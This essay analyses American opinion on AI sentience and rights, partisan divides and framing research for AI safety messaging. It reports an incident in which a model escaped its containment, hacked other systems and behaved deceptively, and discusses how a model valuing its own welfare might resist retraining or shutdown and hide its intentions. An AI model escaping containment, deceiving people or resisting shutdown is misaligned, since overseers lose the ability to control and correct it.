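Support for giving sentient AI legal rights fell from 38 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2026. In the latest survey, 85 percent wanted sentient AI to be subservient to humans. These percentages exclude people who chose "no opinion", and the scale has no neutral answer, so the results make opinion look firmer than it is.

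The institute wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the decline. Fear of AI probably explains more of the decline than doubts about whether machines have feelings. In 2026 people attributed emotions to AI about as much as in 2021, but the share who thought AI could be harmful had risen from 69 to 82 percent. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the institute, told Gault that AI had stopped being science fiction and become "a personal and political issue", and mentioned data centers and lost jobs.

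### Liberals, conservatives and sentient AI

The most detailed evidence on politics is five years old. In *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults to rate from 0 to 100 how much the law should protect the welfare of nine groups. They told respondents to assume that sentient AI existed. Sentient AI averaged 50, slightly above corporations (48) and far below animals (73). About a third of respondents thought that sentient AI would include at least some "persons", and about the same share thought it should be able to sue in at least some cases.

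Liberals wanted more legal protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to accept it as a person, but there was no clear political difference on lawsuits. The difference on personhood was modest. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and each step toward the liberal end multiplied the odds of accepting personhood by about 1.1. If a centrist had a 33 percent chance of accepting it, a strong conservative would have had about a 27 percent chance and a strong liberal about 40 percent. The partisan gap was probably smaller than this 13-point gap between the ends of the scale.

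*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The questions covered AI systems with "subjective experience", meaning the ability to perceive and feel from their own point of view. Both groups were divided over whether the welfare of such systems should be protected for their own sake. On a scale from −2 to +2, the public's average answer was 0.1, compared with 0.2 for corporations and 1.6 for animals. An exploratory analysis in the supplement linked right-wing views to lower support for protection.

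Both studies recruited members of the public through Prolific, a paid survey website. When Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 Prolific users, the users were more liberal than the national sample but showed less moral concern for AI, so the totals in both studies may be too low. A difference between liberals and conservatives among Prolific users could still hold nationally, but the AIMS comparison suggests that ideology is not the main influence on concern for AI.

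There is no good current estimate of the partisan gap on AI welfare. The institute's 2026 release doesn't break down answers by party, and neither do the topline results of *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely voters that tested the wording of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In that poll, 70 percent agreed that AI must not get legal personhood or be designed to deserve it, 13 percent disagreed and 17 percent weren't sure. When voters had to choose between pairs of principles, they picked this one 48 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for human control of AI.

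The 2021 gap may have changed, because general attitudes toward AI have changed. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a 2021 study that linked conservatism to distrust of AI. YouGov (2026) found in February that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI. Navigator Research found that favorable views of AI outnumbered unfavorable ones by 17 points among Republicans and by 2 among Democrats. But someone can trust AI as a tool without caring how people treat it, so these results don't show that Republicans have become more open to AI welfare.

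### Hypothetical machines and real products

People answering survey questions about sentient AI have to assume that the AI is sentient, but in practice they would argue about whether it is. If a company sold a chatbot that claimed to suffer, the company might deny the claim, some users would believe it, and experts would disagree.

In 2026, 31 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 17 percent thought some AI was already sentient. People who held both opinions had a reason to want rights for an existing system. They would make up only about 5 percent of people if the two opinions were unrelated (0.31 × 0.17), and at most 17 percent.

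However, people don't seem to reason this way. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a supplementary 2023 survey about AI in general instead of sentient AI. Twenty-seven percent supported legal rights for AI, although only about 19 percent thought any AI was sentient. Some supporters may have had other reasons, and others may have been expressing a general feeling about AI.

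Small changes in a question also make a large difference. In the study by Dreksler and colleagues, 31 percent of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience and 41 percent disagreed. Later the same year, 66 percent of the national AIMS sample supported a global ban on developing sentient AI. Leaving out people who took no side in the first survey raises its figure to 43 percent, which removes about 12 points of the 35-point gap. Among Prolific users who answered the AIMS question, 57 percent supported the ban, so the choice of panel accounts for another 9 points. The remaining 14 probably come from the wording and the rest of the questionnaire.

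Campaigns for and against AI personhood could each claim public support. In the 2023 supplement, half of respondents agreed that if a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, developed the capacity to suffer, "we must respect their personhood." In *AI Principles*, 70 percent agreed that AI must not be granted legal personhood. Many people could agree with both statements, since the first is about a model that can suffer and the second is about legal status.

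Hypothetical questions also leave out what people would have to give up. A person may think a sentient AI deserves respect but complain when a companion app refuses to talk, or when its price rises to pay for welfare measures. Few people have thought about the subject, so most would be open to the first persuasive account they heard from a company, a politician or a friend.

### Forecasts of conflict

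Caviola expects disagreement over AI rights to grow because people will have strong motives on both sides. Companies would lose money if they had to limit how they used AI workers, and their customers would not want to pay more. Other people would fear that AI with more autonomy could escape human control. People who have emotional bonds with AI companions, or who morally object to cruelty, would want AI to be treated better. The AI systems themselves might ask for this too.

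Consumer demand could make the conflict worse. Caviola thinks some people will want AI companions that really have human feelings, including a wish not to be switched off, and that companies will try to build them unless the law forbids it. The same customers might ignore AI systems that work out of sight, much as people who love their dogs eat meat from factory farms. Activists would then have a harder time campaigning for those systems than for the companions.

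Birch's "social ruptures" would arise from a disagreement about whether AI systems have feelings. Compromise is difficult because each side thinks the other is seriously mistaken, and no accepted test can show which is right. Disputes over money are easier to settle because companies and customers can share a cost.

Anthis also predicts a growing divide between people who "want to coevolve with AI" and people who oppose it outright. Anthis told Gault about a recent conference in Berkeley where AI models spoke with attendees through loudspeakers and asked questions during talks.

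The AIMS results don't yet show polarization. The share of people who want to ban AI has grown, but the share who believe it is sentient has not. If the public were splitting, both should have grown. Average concern for AI has fallen, and people feel less socially connected to it than they did in 2023, though a small group could have become much more attached to AI without changing the average. Early attempts to start a movement also failed. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that one of the company's models was sentient, and few people took up the cause. Caviola thinks that Lemoine was too early.

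### Where the line might fall

**Party.** The ideological differences in the two Prolific studies point toward Democrats as the more sympathetic party, and Republicans have sponsored nearly all the personhood bans. But most Democrats in the Oklahoma and Tennessee Houses voted for those bans, and Democratic candidates now campaign against the companies that would benefit if the public came to see their products as persons. Commentators on both sides are skeptical. In October 2026 the conservative columnist Daniel McCarthy wrote that nobody can be cruel to a toaster or a computer program (McCarthy, in *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?*). The left-leaning site Talking Points Memo doesn't disagree about consciousness, to judge from the headline of Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*

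**Religion.** People who believe that only humans have souls have a reason to reject AI sentience that no experiment could overturn, and several sponsors of the bans have cited such beliefs. But secular people aren't necessarily more sympathetic. In the comparison by Pauketat and colleagues, 36 percent of the Prolific users and 22 percent of the national sample were non-religious, yet the Prolific users showed less concern for AI. This is weak evidence about the effect of religion, because the two samples differed in many other ways.

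Younger adults are more likely to use AI companions. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Rainie and Husser screened 4,031 American internet users in May 2026 and classified 27 percent as companion users, people who use chatbots for emotional or social purposes. The share was 36 percent among people under 30, 38 percent among those aged 30 to 49, and 14 percent among those 65 and older. But the Annenberg survey from summer 2026 found that people under 30 were more likely than those over 64 to expect AI to harm the country. Many young people may both use AI companions and resent the industry that makes them.

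The use of AI companions could produce the strongest feelings, and those feelings would cut across the parties. Rainie and Husser found that 33 percent of companion users were Democrats and 32 percent were Republicans. Republican users were, if anything, slightly more attached, so a Republican leader who mocked people for caring about chatbots would be mocking some Republican voters. Thirty-two percent of Republican users often felt better after talking to AI, compared with 23 percent of Democratic users, and 25 percent found it more reliable or supportive than friends or family, compared with 18 percent of Democratic users.

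However, devoted users are a small group. In the survey, 24 percent of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", or about 6 percent of all the internet users surveyed (0.27 × 0.24). They might not want rights for AI either, because a person who depends on a companion has a reason to stop the company from deleting it, but not to give it the freedom to leave.

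For now, public opinion therefore seems more likely to divide by people's attachment to AI than by party. That could change if a prominent politician took up either side, because few voters feel strongly enough about the issue to resist cues from their own leaders.

### Anthropic and Suleyman

AI companies already disagree publicly about AI welfare. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective November 12. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reported that the rule covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. A statement of uncertainty can easily become a headline about a conscious machine, as in the New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Suggests AI Model May Be Conscious Amid Growing Public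 Distrust*.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In 2025 he called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous", as Dreksler and colleagues note. After Anthropic's ban, he argued that telling models during training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

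A model that has learned to treat its own welfare as important might treat retraining or shutdown as a harm, and then resist it or hide its intentions. This behavior would be dangerous even if the model felt nothing, so people can accept the argument whether they think AI consciousness is impossible or likely.

The argument applies less clearly to Anthropic's ban, which is a rule for customers. A company can stop people from tormenting a model without teaching the model to value itself, although later models may learn about the rule from their training data. It is also uncertain whether teaching a model to value itself makes it harder to control. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, only one of them on statements that its welfare matters, and comparing how often each resists shutdown. If Suleyman is right, the copy trained on those statements should resist more.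 Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI agent with something to lose has a reason to obey the law. If so, some protections might make advanced systems easier to control.

Both companies have a stake in the debate. Microsoft sells AI as a tool for work and would face new costs if customers or courts decided that AI had interests. Anthropic would face the same costs, but it may also gain from a reputation for acting ethically, or from the impression that its models are advanced enough that they might have interests.

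The dispute has not followed party lines, but it could. Anthropic has quarreled with the Trump administration over military uses of AI and safety laws. If voters came to see AI welfare as Anthropic's cause, some Republicans might oppose it for that reason alone, and Democrats who distrust every AI company might not defend it.

### Allies and opponents

Supporters of AI safety and supporters of AI welfare can agree or conflict, depending on the policy. The entries below are judgments, because no pollster has asked both groups about these choices.

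| Policy | People concerned about AI's welfare | People worried about losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not building systems that might be sentient | Mostly in favor | Mostly in favor |
| Slowing AI development | Mostly in favor | Mostly in favor |
| Letting a chatbot end abusive conversations | In favor | Little at stake |
| Training a model to value its own welfare | Divided | Mostly against |
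| Giving AI a right to keep running | Often in favor | Against |
| Constantly monitoring and retraining models | Often uneasy | In favor |

The proposal not to build possibly sentient systems has the widest appeal. In 2026, 69 percent of the AIMS sample supported a ban on developing them, and 64 percent said that sentient AI would deserve respect. Unless many people had no opinion, at least 33 percent must have held both views. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has signers on the left and the right, also opposes designing AI that would deserve personhood.

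Many people could join this coalition out of fear for humans. Dreksler and colleagues found that 59 percent of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. They also found that concern for the systems can affect support for an AI project. They asked people to imagine working for a company whose largest model had developed subjective experience. Support for the project was 42 percent among people who read nothing more about it and 21 percent among those who read that the company had no safeguards against painful experiences for the model.

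The coalition is weaker than the 69 percent suggests. In the same survey, 41 percent of the public agreed that developers should never build such systems and 31 percent disagreed, but only 31 percent supported a government ban and 41 percent opposed it. Among AI researchers, only 17 percent thought developers should never build them. A law would also need a way to tell which systems might be sentient. Without one, a ban could be read as covering almost every advanced model or none of them, and companies would lobby for the reading that covers none.

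Two other groups would oppose the coalition for opposite reasons. One group wants to build advanced AI and treat it purely as a tool, which is close to Suleyman's position. The other, like the people Anthis describes, wants to build it and live with it as something closer to a companion species. A Republican who admires the technology industry could belong to the first group, and a Republican with an AI companion could belong to the second.

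People worried about losing control of AI and people concerned about its welfare would find it hardest to stay united if a company built a possibly sentient system anyway. The first group would want the option of shutting it down at once, which some of the second group would see as killing it. Even if the two groups had campaigned together for years to stop anyone from building such a system, they would then be on opposite sides. Most supporters of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders reported, so politicians in either party would find it safer to side with those who wanted to shut it down.

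## How much framing can change

Supporters of AI safety can't control what party leaders say about AI, but they can choose how to describe it themselves. People use the word "framing" for three different things, and how much it could help keep voters from dividing by party depends on which one they mean.

### Three meanings of framing

Framing can mean stating the same facts in different words. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), people chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The safer option was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22 percent when it was described as leaving 400 to die. Across 146 experiments on moral judgments, with 49,564 participants, changes of this kind had a moderate average effect of half a standard deviation. The true average may be smaller, because studies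 that found little or no effect were probably less likely to be published.

In politics, framing more often means stressing one consideration over another. Two supporters of the same AI bill may give different reasons for it, one talking about children and the other about terrorism. Campaigners also call it reframing when they find a new person to talk about an issue. The table applies all three changes to an invented bill that would require safety tests for powerful AI systems.

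| What changes | One version | Another version | Does the party signal change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "95 percent of AI systems would pass the test." | "5 percent of AI systems would fail the test." | No |
| Emphasis | "The test would protect children from dangerous chatbots." | "The test would stop terrorists from using AI to build weapons." | No |
| Messenger | "A Democratic senator supports the test." | "A Republican senator supports the test." | Yes |

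Voters who read about children or terrorists get a reason to support the bill, but they learn which party is for it only when the messenger changes.

Changing a word can narrow the partisan gap when voters already associate that word with one party. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2009), in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, asked 898 Americans to choose between products that were identical except that one included a charge for its carbon emissions. Republicans and independents were less willing to pay the charge when it was called a "tax" than when it was called an "offset", while the wording made no difference to Democrats. Calling the charge an offset probably narrowed the gap because Republican politicians had spent decades attacking taxes.

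### Competing arguments

Most framing experiments show people only one side of an issue, which rarely happens in politics. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave adults and students different mixtures of arguments on two issues, a plan to limit urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. On urban growth, the strong arguments were about open space and economic costs, and the weak ones were about community life and voters' competence to judge the plan. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people saw it. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other, and a weak argument could backfire when people saw it next to a strong one.

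*Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) reports their later experiments, in which timing also mattered. Opposing messages neutralized each other when they arrived together. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A campaign that persuaded voters to support AI testing in the summer could therefore lose most of what it had gained if its opponents spoke last before the election.

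### The audience's moral values

Advocates can also argue from values their audience already holds. Stanford News (2015) describes studies by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer in which conservatives found an argument for same-sex marriage more persuasive when it appealed to patriotism than when it appealed to fairness and equality. Arguments that matched the audience's values were also more persuasive to conservatives on national health insurance, and to liberals on military spending and making English the official language.

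People seldom appeal to their opponents' values without help. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered successful writers a chance to win $50. Seventy-four percent appealed to liberal values, and only 9 percent to values that conservatives hold more strongly, such as loyalty and respect for authority. About a third contradicted conservative values. AI safety advocates who write for conservative readers may well make the same mistake.

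More recent evidence gives less reason to expect much from moral reframing. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers a study that presented environmental protection as patriotic. When Voit and colleagues repeated it in 2026, appeals to conservative values did not bring conservatives closer to liberals. Another experiment, on climate messages with 715 American adults, found no benefit from matching a message to the reader's values, though a mismatch made the message seem less effective.

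The method may also rest on wrong assumptions about the audience. In three experiments with 3,455 people, care and compassion was the top moral value for most liberals and most conservatives. Messages matched to each person's top value modestly raised concern about climate change and support for climate policy across the political spectrum, but messages based on a wrong guess about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives. A campaign that assumes every Republican cares most about national strength could therefore alienate some of the people it hopes to persuade.

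Even a campaign that matched its appeals to each side's values would narrow the partisan gap only if its appeal to conservatives worked better than its appeal to liberals.

### New reasons for an old policy

Climate campaigners have tried to win over doubters by talking about jobs or health instead of warming. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) tested whether this works in two experiments with 1,664 Americans. Participants read a text that justified climate policy by its effect on climate risks, the economy, community life or public health. The experiments then measured their support for government policy and their willingness to change their own behavior and to act as environmentally minded citizens.

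The new justifications barely changed any of the three measures, and none of the average effects was statistically significant. They also didn't work on people who doubted that climate change was serious. The largest apparent effects on that group's policy support were negative, though these could have been due to chance.

Bernauer and McGrath think most participants had already heard so many arguments about climate change that one more paragraph couldn't do much, a problem researchers call "pretreatment". They acknowledge that reframing may still work on people who know little about an issue or have weak opinions about it. Many voters fit that description on AI, so new arguments for or against AI safety may have more effect now than after two more election campaigns.

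### Arguments against a leader's word

A good argument can persuade people even when their party leader disagrees with it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues with about 4,500 Americans. Some participants read a message containing arguments and evidence, some learned that Donald Trump or Joe Biden took the opposite position, and some received both. The leaders' positions often had more effect than the arguments. But the arguments persuaded people about as much when they knew their leader disagreed as when they weren't told the leader's position. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) reanalyzed the data and confirmed the result.

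Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that people treated the party leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. To see what this means for the partisan gap, suppose that 55 percent of each party supports AI testing, a good argument adds 5 points, and a party leader's position adds or subtracts 8.

| What voters hear | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Partisan gap |
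|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| The argument | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Democratic leader for, Republican leader against | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
| The argument and both leaders | 68% | 52% | 16 points |

The argument restores a Republican majority for testing, which could matter a great deal to a senator deciding how to vote. But the gap between the parties is 16 points with or without it. This suggests that persuasion can keep a policy popular in both parties after their leaders divide, without stopping the division.

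Participants in the experiment also learned only a leader's position, not the reasons that friendly television hosts and commentators would have supplied in real life. Chong and Druckman's results suggest that those reasons could have canceled the argument's effect, even though the leader's position alone did not. In the experiment on offshore drilling and immigration by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, people who read that the parties were far apart sided with their own party even when the opposing argument was stronger. The results of the two studies differ on how much a partisan fight makes arguments less persuasive, and Tappin and his colleagues have better evidence because they tested 24 issues rather than two. However, they did not tell participants that the parties were far apart, so the two studies may not have tested the same thing.

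The climate result is easier to reconcile with the others. Bernauer and McGrath compared new reasons for a policy with the usual reason, on an issue people knew well, whereas Tappin, Berinsky and Rand compared arguments and evidence with no message. An argument can therefore work better than no message even if it works no better than another argument. Feinberg and Willer's appeals worked better than arguments poorly suited to their audience, which is a low standard if the poor fit itself put people off.

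### Measuring a change in the gap

Few framing experiments can show whether a message changes the partisan gap, because this takes many more participants than showing that it raises support. In an experiment with 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, half of whom read the message, the margin of error for the message's overall effect is about 6 points. For the difference between its effects on the two parties, the margin is about 12 points. Researchers would need 4,000 people to bring that down to 6.

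An experiment can therefore find "no difference between the parties" simply because it was too small. *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power* tested messages about health and justice on 944 Democrats, 421 Republicans and 219 independents. The messages' effects did not differ detectably by party, and Democrats remained more willing than Republicans to take collective action. This is consistent with the invented table, but with only 421 Republicans, the study could easily have missed a modest narrowing of the gap between the parties.

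### Extinction, jobs and children

The largest experiments on AI messages concern a dispute among people who already worry about AI, some of whom fear that talk of human extinction distracts the public from present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the three sets would differ only in topic.

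The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In two of the experiments, the average rating rose by 0.28 and 0.25 on a five-point scale, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the third, larger experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

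Hoes and Gilardi, academics at the University of Zurich, weren't testing messages for a campaign. Their results suggest that advocates can talk about extinction without making people care less about jobs or bias. But the participants came from Prolific, saw the headlines once and answered straight away. The main results also combine liberals and conservatives, so they don't show whether the headlines brought the two groups closer.

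A message can change what people believe without making them want to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues urge advocates to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk did worst.

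This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't call every one excellent. But it only ranks the 18 messages against each other. It doesn't measure how much any of them raises support for AI regulation, so even the lowest-ranked message could be effective. There was no control group, and nobody checked whether participants later signed a petition or called a representative. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected political action with the risk to their own jobs, which weakens the case for the winning theme.

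Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. A single sentence about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the result for the whole mental health category. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand AI rules, so they have good reason to look for messages that work, but also some interest in showing that such messages exist.

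Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle overall, but they may be the most interesting for keeping AI out of party politics because they appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. If Republicans support an AI rule less than Democrats do, a message that appeals especially to Republicans could narrow the gap more than a message about jobs that appeals to everyone. The same message could widen the gap on a rule that Republicans already favor.

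### A warning and an incident

Conservatives may also doubt a catastrophic risk because of who is warning them about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to scripts. The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

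Before the second round, the full story came out about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and future dangers no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

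The new script changed the framing in two senses, by removing the executives and by adding evidence. It also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanizing instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have helped, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear the old or new script. It also does not name a client or publish the number of participants or their scores. The result suggests a promising experiment, and it fits a broader pattern in which evidence persuades people more reliably than a new slogan.

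In both rounds, conservatives were more receptive to particular measures than to the general idea of "more regulation". The word "regulation" may therefore put conservatives off AI policy somewhat as "tax" puts them off carbon policy. Participants supported six policies, including federal testing, an emergency off switch and stronger controls on chip exports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. An advocate who asks for an off switch may therefore not need to convince a conservative that AI could end humanity.

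Engagious also tested a script for the other side, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and economic growth. This is only limited evidence that the other side's messages would fail, because Engagious chose the claims, and opponents with a large budget would test their own script and drop the parts that failed. Some conservative men had already come up with a better argument on their own, that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, although most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

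### Statements without their speakers

In a January 2026 survey for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone asked voters about statements by Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley, the investor Marc Andreessen and others without saying who had made each one. The survey therefore didn't measure the speakers' influence. The institute's summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, names the speakers but doesn't mention that voters weren't told who they were. A reader could easily conclude that voters trust the Pope more than Andreessen on AI, which the survey didn't test.

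The most popular statement was the Pope's call for moral discernment, which hardly anyone would oppose. Andreessen's statement calling the spread of AI a moral obligation was the least popular, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing. A more modest statement by Altman about scientific progress did better, with 38 percent agreeing and 18 percent disagreeing, though its different subject may also have helped. The institute that chose the statements campaigns for AI regulation, though some respondents complained that the survey favored the industry.

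The same survey included a randomized experiment that did mention parties. Each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress who took one position on AI, then said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state AI laws hurt Republican candidates only in the 17 states where Trump had done best, and it hurt them there among both Republican and Democratic voters. Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's predictions about their own votes literally. The experiment measured opinions of the candidates, so it can't show whether a Republican endorsement would change Republicans' views of the policy.

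### Both sides at once

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to a real debate. The University of Maryland program briefed 1,202 adults on several AI proposals, then gave them the strongest arguments for and against each. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material. On rules for AI systems that make important decisions about people's lives, 77 to 84 percent found the supporting arguments convincing, compared with 59 to 69 percent for the opposing arguments, which included the claim that caution would hurt innovation.

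After reading both sides, 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats wanted the government to test such systems before anyone used them. The parties were even closer on requiring companies to disclose how they had trained a system, with 77 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats in favor. Because respondents had read the objections, these majorities are more impressive than those from a question that mentions only benefits.

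However, every participant read the arguments, so the survey can't show whether reading them changed anyone's mind or narrowed the gap. The participants came from opt-in panels, and only 7.9 percent of those invited took part. The arguments also had no party labels. In a real campaign, a Republican would probably hear the case against testing from Republicans and the case for it from Democrats.

The program had asked the same questions in March 2024, when Biden was president. Overall support for tests before use was 81 percent then and 79 percent in the summer of 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order and published a plan that opposed regulation. Support for a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control fell further, from 81 to 74 percent. If Trump's opposition had already turned many Republicans against testing, support for it should have fallen by more than two points. But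 most Republicans may not have known his position, so the comparison doesn't show that their support would survive a loud campaign against testing.

Moral appeals have occasionally had lasting effects. Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty found in 2013 that appeals to conservative values made conservatives more likely to recycle, and the effect lasted 14 weeks. But recycling was not a national political dispute, and no party leader was campaigning against it at the time. None of the AI tests here re-interviewed participants weeks later, after they had heard their own leaders attack the policy.

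### Changing the messenger

The choice of messenger can directly affect the partisan gap, but a messenger who raises support in one party may lower it in the other. Like AI safety, solar geoengineering (cooling the earth by reflecting sunlight away from it) is technical and unfamiliar to most voters. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, researchers randomly varied who described the technology and how. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' average support was 3.85 with a Republican messenger and 3.48 with a Democratic one. Democrats' average support was 5.95 with a Democratic messenger and 5.54 with a Republican one.

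The gap between the two parties' averages would be 2.47 points if everyone heard from a Democrat (5.95 − 3.48) and 1.69 points if everyone heard from a Republican (5.54 − 3.85). Choosing the Republican would narrow the gap by almost a third, but about half of the narrowing would come from lower support among Democrats. A campaign could avoid this loss and raise support in both parties by sending each party its own messenger, but the gap would then be 2.10 points, wider than with a Republican messenger alone.

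Partisan messengers can also do harm. *Endorsements vs. information* describes pandemic experiments in which endorsements from partisan figures often made people less willing to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement pushed people in opposite directions. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often had positive effects and rarely divided people. This favors engineers and military officers over politicians as messengers for AI safety, provided voters don't already associate those experts with a party. But the chief executives of AI companies are experts too, and they didn't persuade conservatives in the Engagious groups.

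A campaign can choose its own messengers, but it can't control who else talks about the issue. Even if it persuaded Hawley to speak in favor of AI testing in Missouri, voters there might still hear far more about testing from the Democratic candidate for president.

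## Whether readiness framing has slowed polarization

Readiness framing is meant to give the parties less to fight over, because people who disagree about whether AI systems will suffer or escape human control can still agree on a plan for either possibility.

Readiness framing should work when a plan costs little enough to be worthwhile even to people who think the risk is low. Suppose a plan would prevent an AI disaster that would cost $1 billion. The plan is worth $20 million to a voter who thinks the disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening, and $400 million to one who thinks the chance is 40 percent. Both should support the plan if it costs $10 million. If it costs $100 million, only the second should, and they will again disagree about the plan because they disagree about how likely the disaster is.

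A vote for a cheap plan is weak evidence that readiness framing slows polarization, since the plan might have passed however it was described. Lawmakers from both parties can also pass a plan while their voters keep dividing over the underlying issue. To show this effect, researchers would have to compare voters' opinions with what they would have been without the framing.

### Preparing for AI sentience

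The Harder Problem Project, a small nonprofit in Portland, Oregon, applies readiness framing to AI sentience. It takes no position on whether any current AI system is sentient. Its director, Tony Rost, has criticized the state bans on AI personhood. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors finance charitable projects, the group argued that every major debate has a critical period before "lines are drawn", and that the debate over AI consciousness is in that period now.

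The group has written a 20-page guide for journalists and discussion guides for teachers, and reports that it has briefed journalists from the Guardian, Semafor and Politico. It asked for about $49,000 to produce more materials, including a one-page card of phrases for reporters to avoid and a primer for therapists whose patients become attached to AI. The funding request included no plan to measure whether people who used these materials became less divided.

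*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026), the most ambitious product of readiness framing, ranks 30 countries and the European Union by scoring them from 0 to 100 on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI. Each score combines six categories with different weights.

| Category | Weight | United Kingdom | United States | Average of all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy environment | 20% | 55 | 35 | 38 |
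| Institutional engagement | 15% | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Research environment | 15% | 70 | 75 | 50 |
| Professional readiness | 20% | 20 | 25 | 17 |
| Public discourse | 15% | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Overall score | | 49 | 45 | 33 |

The United Kingdom came first, partly because of a 2022 law that set up a committee to advise on animal sentience. Every country scored higher on research than on professional readiness, which covers whether doctors, lawyers, journalists and engineers have any training or guidelines on the subject.

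Language models produced the first scores from a written rubric, and Rost's advisers then reviewed and revised them. Independent experts did not score the countries separately, so nobody knows how closely they would have agreed. The models' totals varied over several rounds of scoring, from 42.5 to 50.4 for the United Kingdom and from 38.5 to 50.3 for the United States, so the order of the two could be due to chance. Rost recommends relying on broad tiers instead of exact ranks.

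The index measures preparation and cannot show whether it affects polarization. It covers only December 2025 and includes no survey of voters by party. It also scores the United States as a whole, which leaves out the state legislatures that passed all four personhood laws. Even if later editions found less polarization in better-prepared countries, the low polarization might have come first and made preparation easier. Democracies averaged 36 on the index and other countries 22, so a high score may largely reflect a country's general openness and wealth.

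The index also reflects a contested view of what counts as preparation. One of the four equal parts of its policy score is "foreclosure status", which appears to penalize countries whose laws rule out moral or legal status for AI. But the sponsors of the personhood bans are also acting in advance. Two legislators could agree that their state should prepare for an AI system seeking rights in court, yet disagree about whether the court should be allowed to consider the claim.

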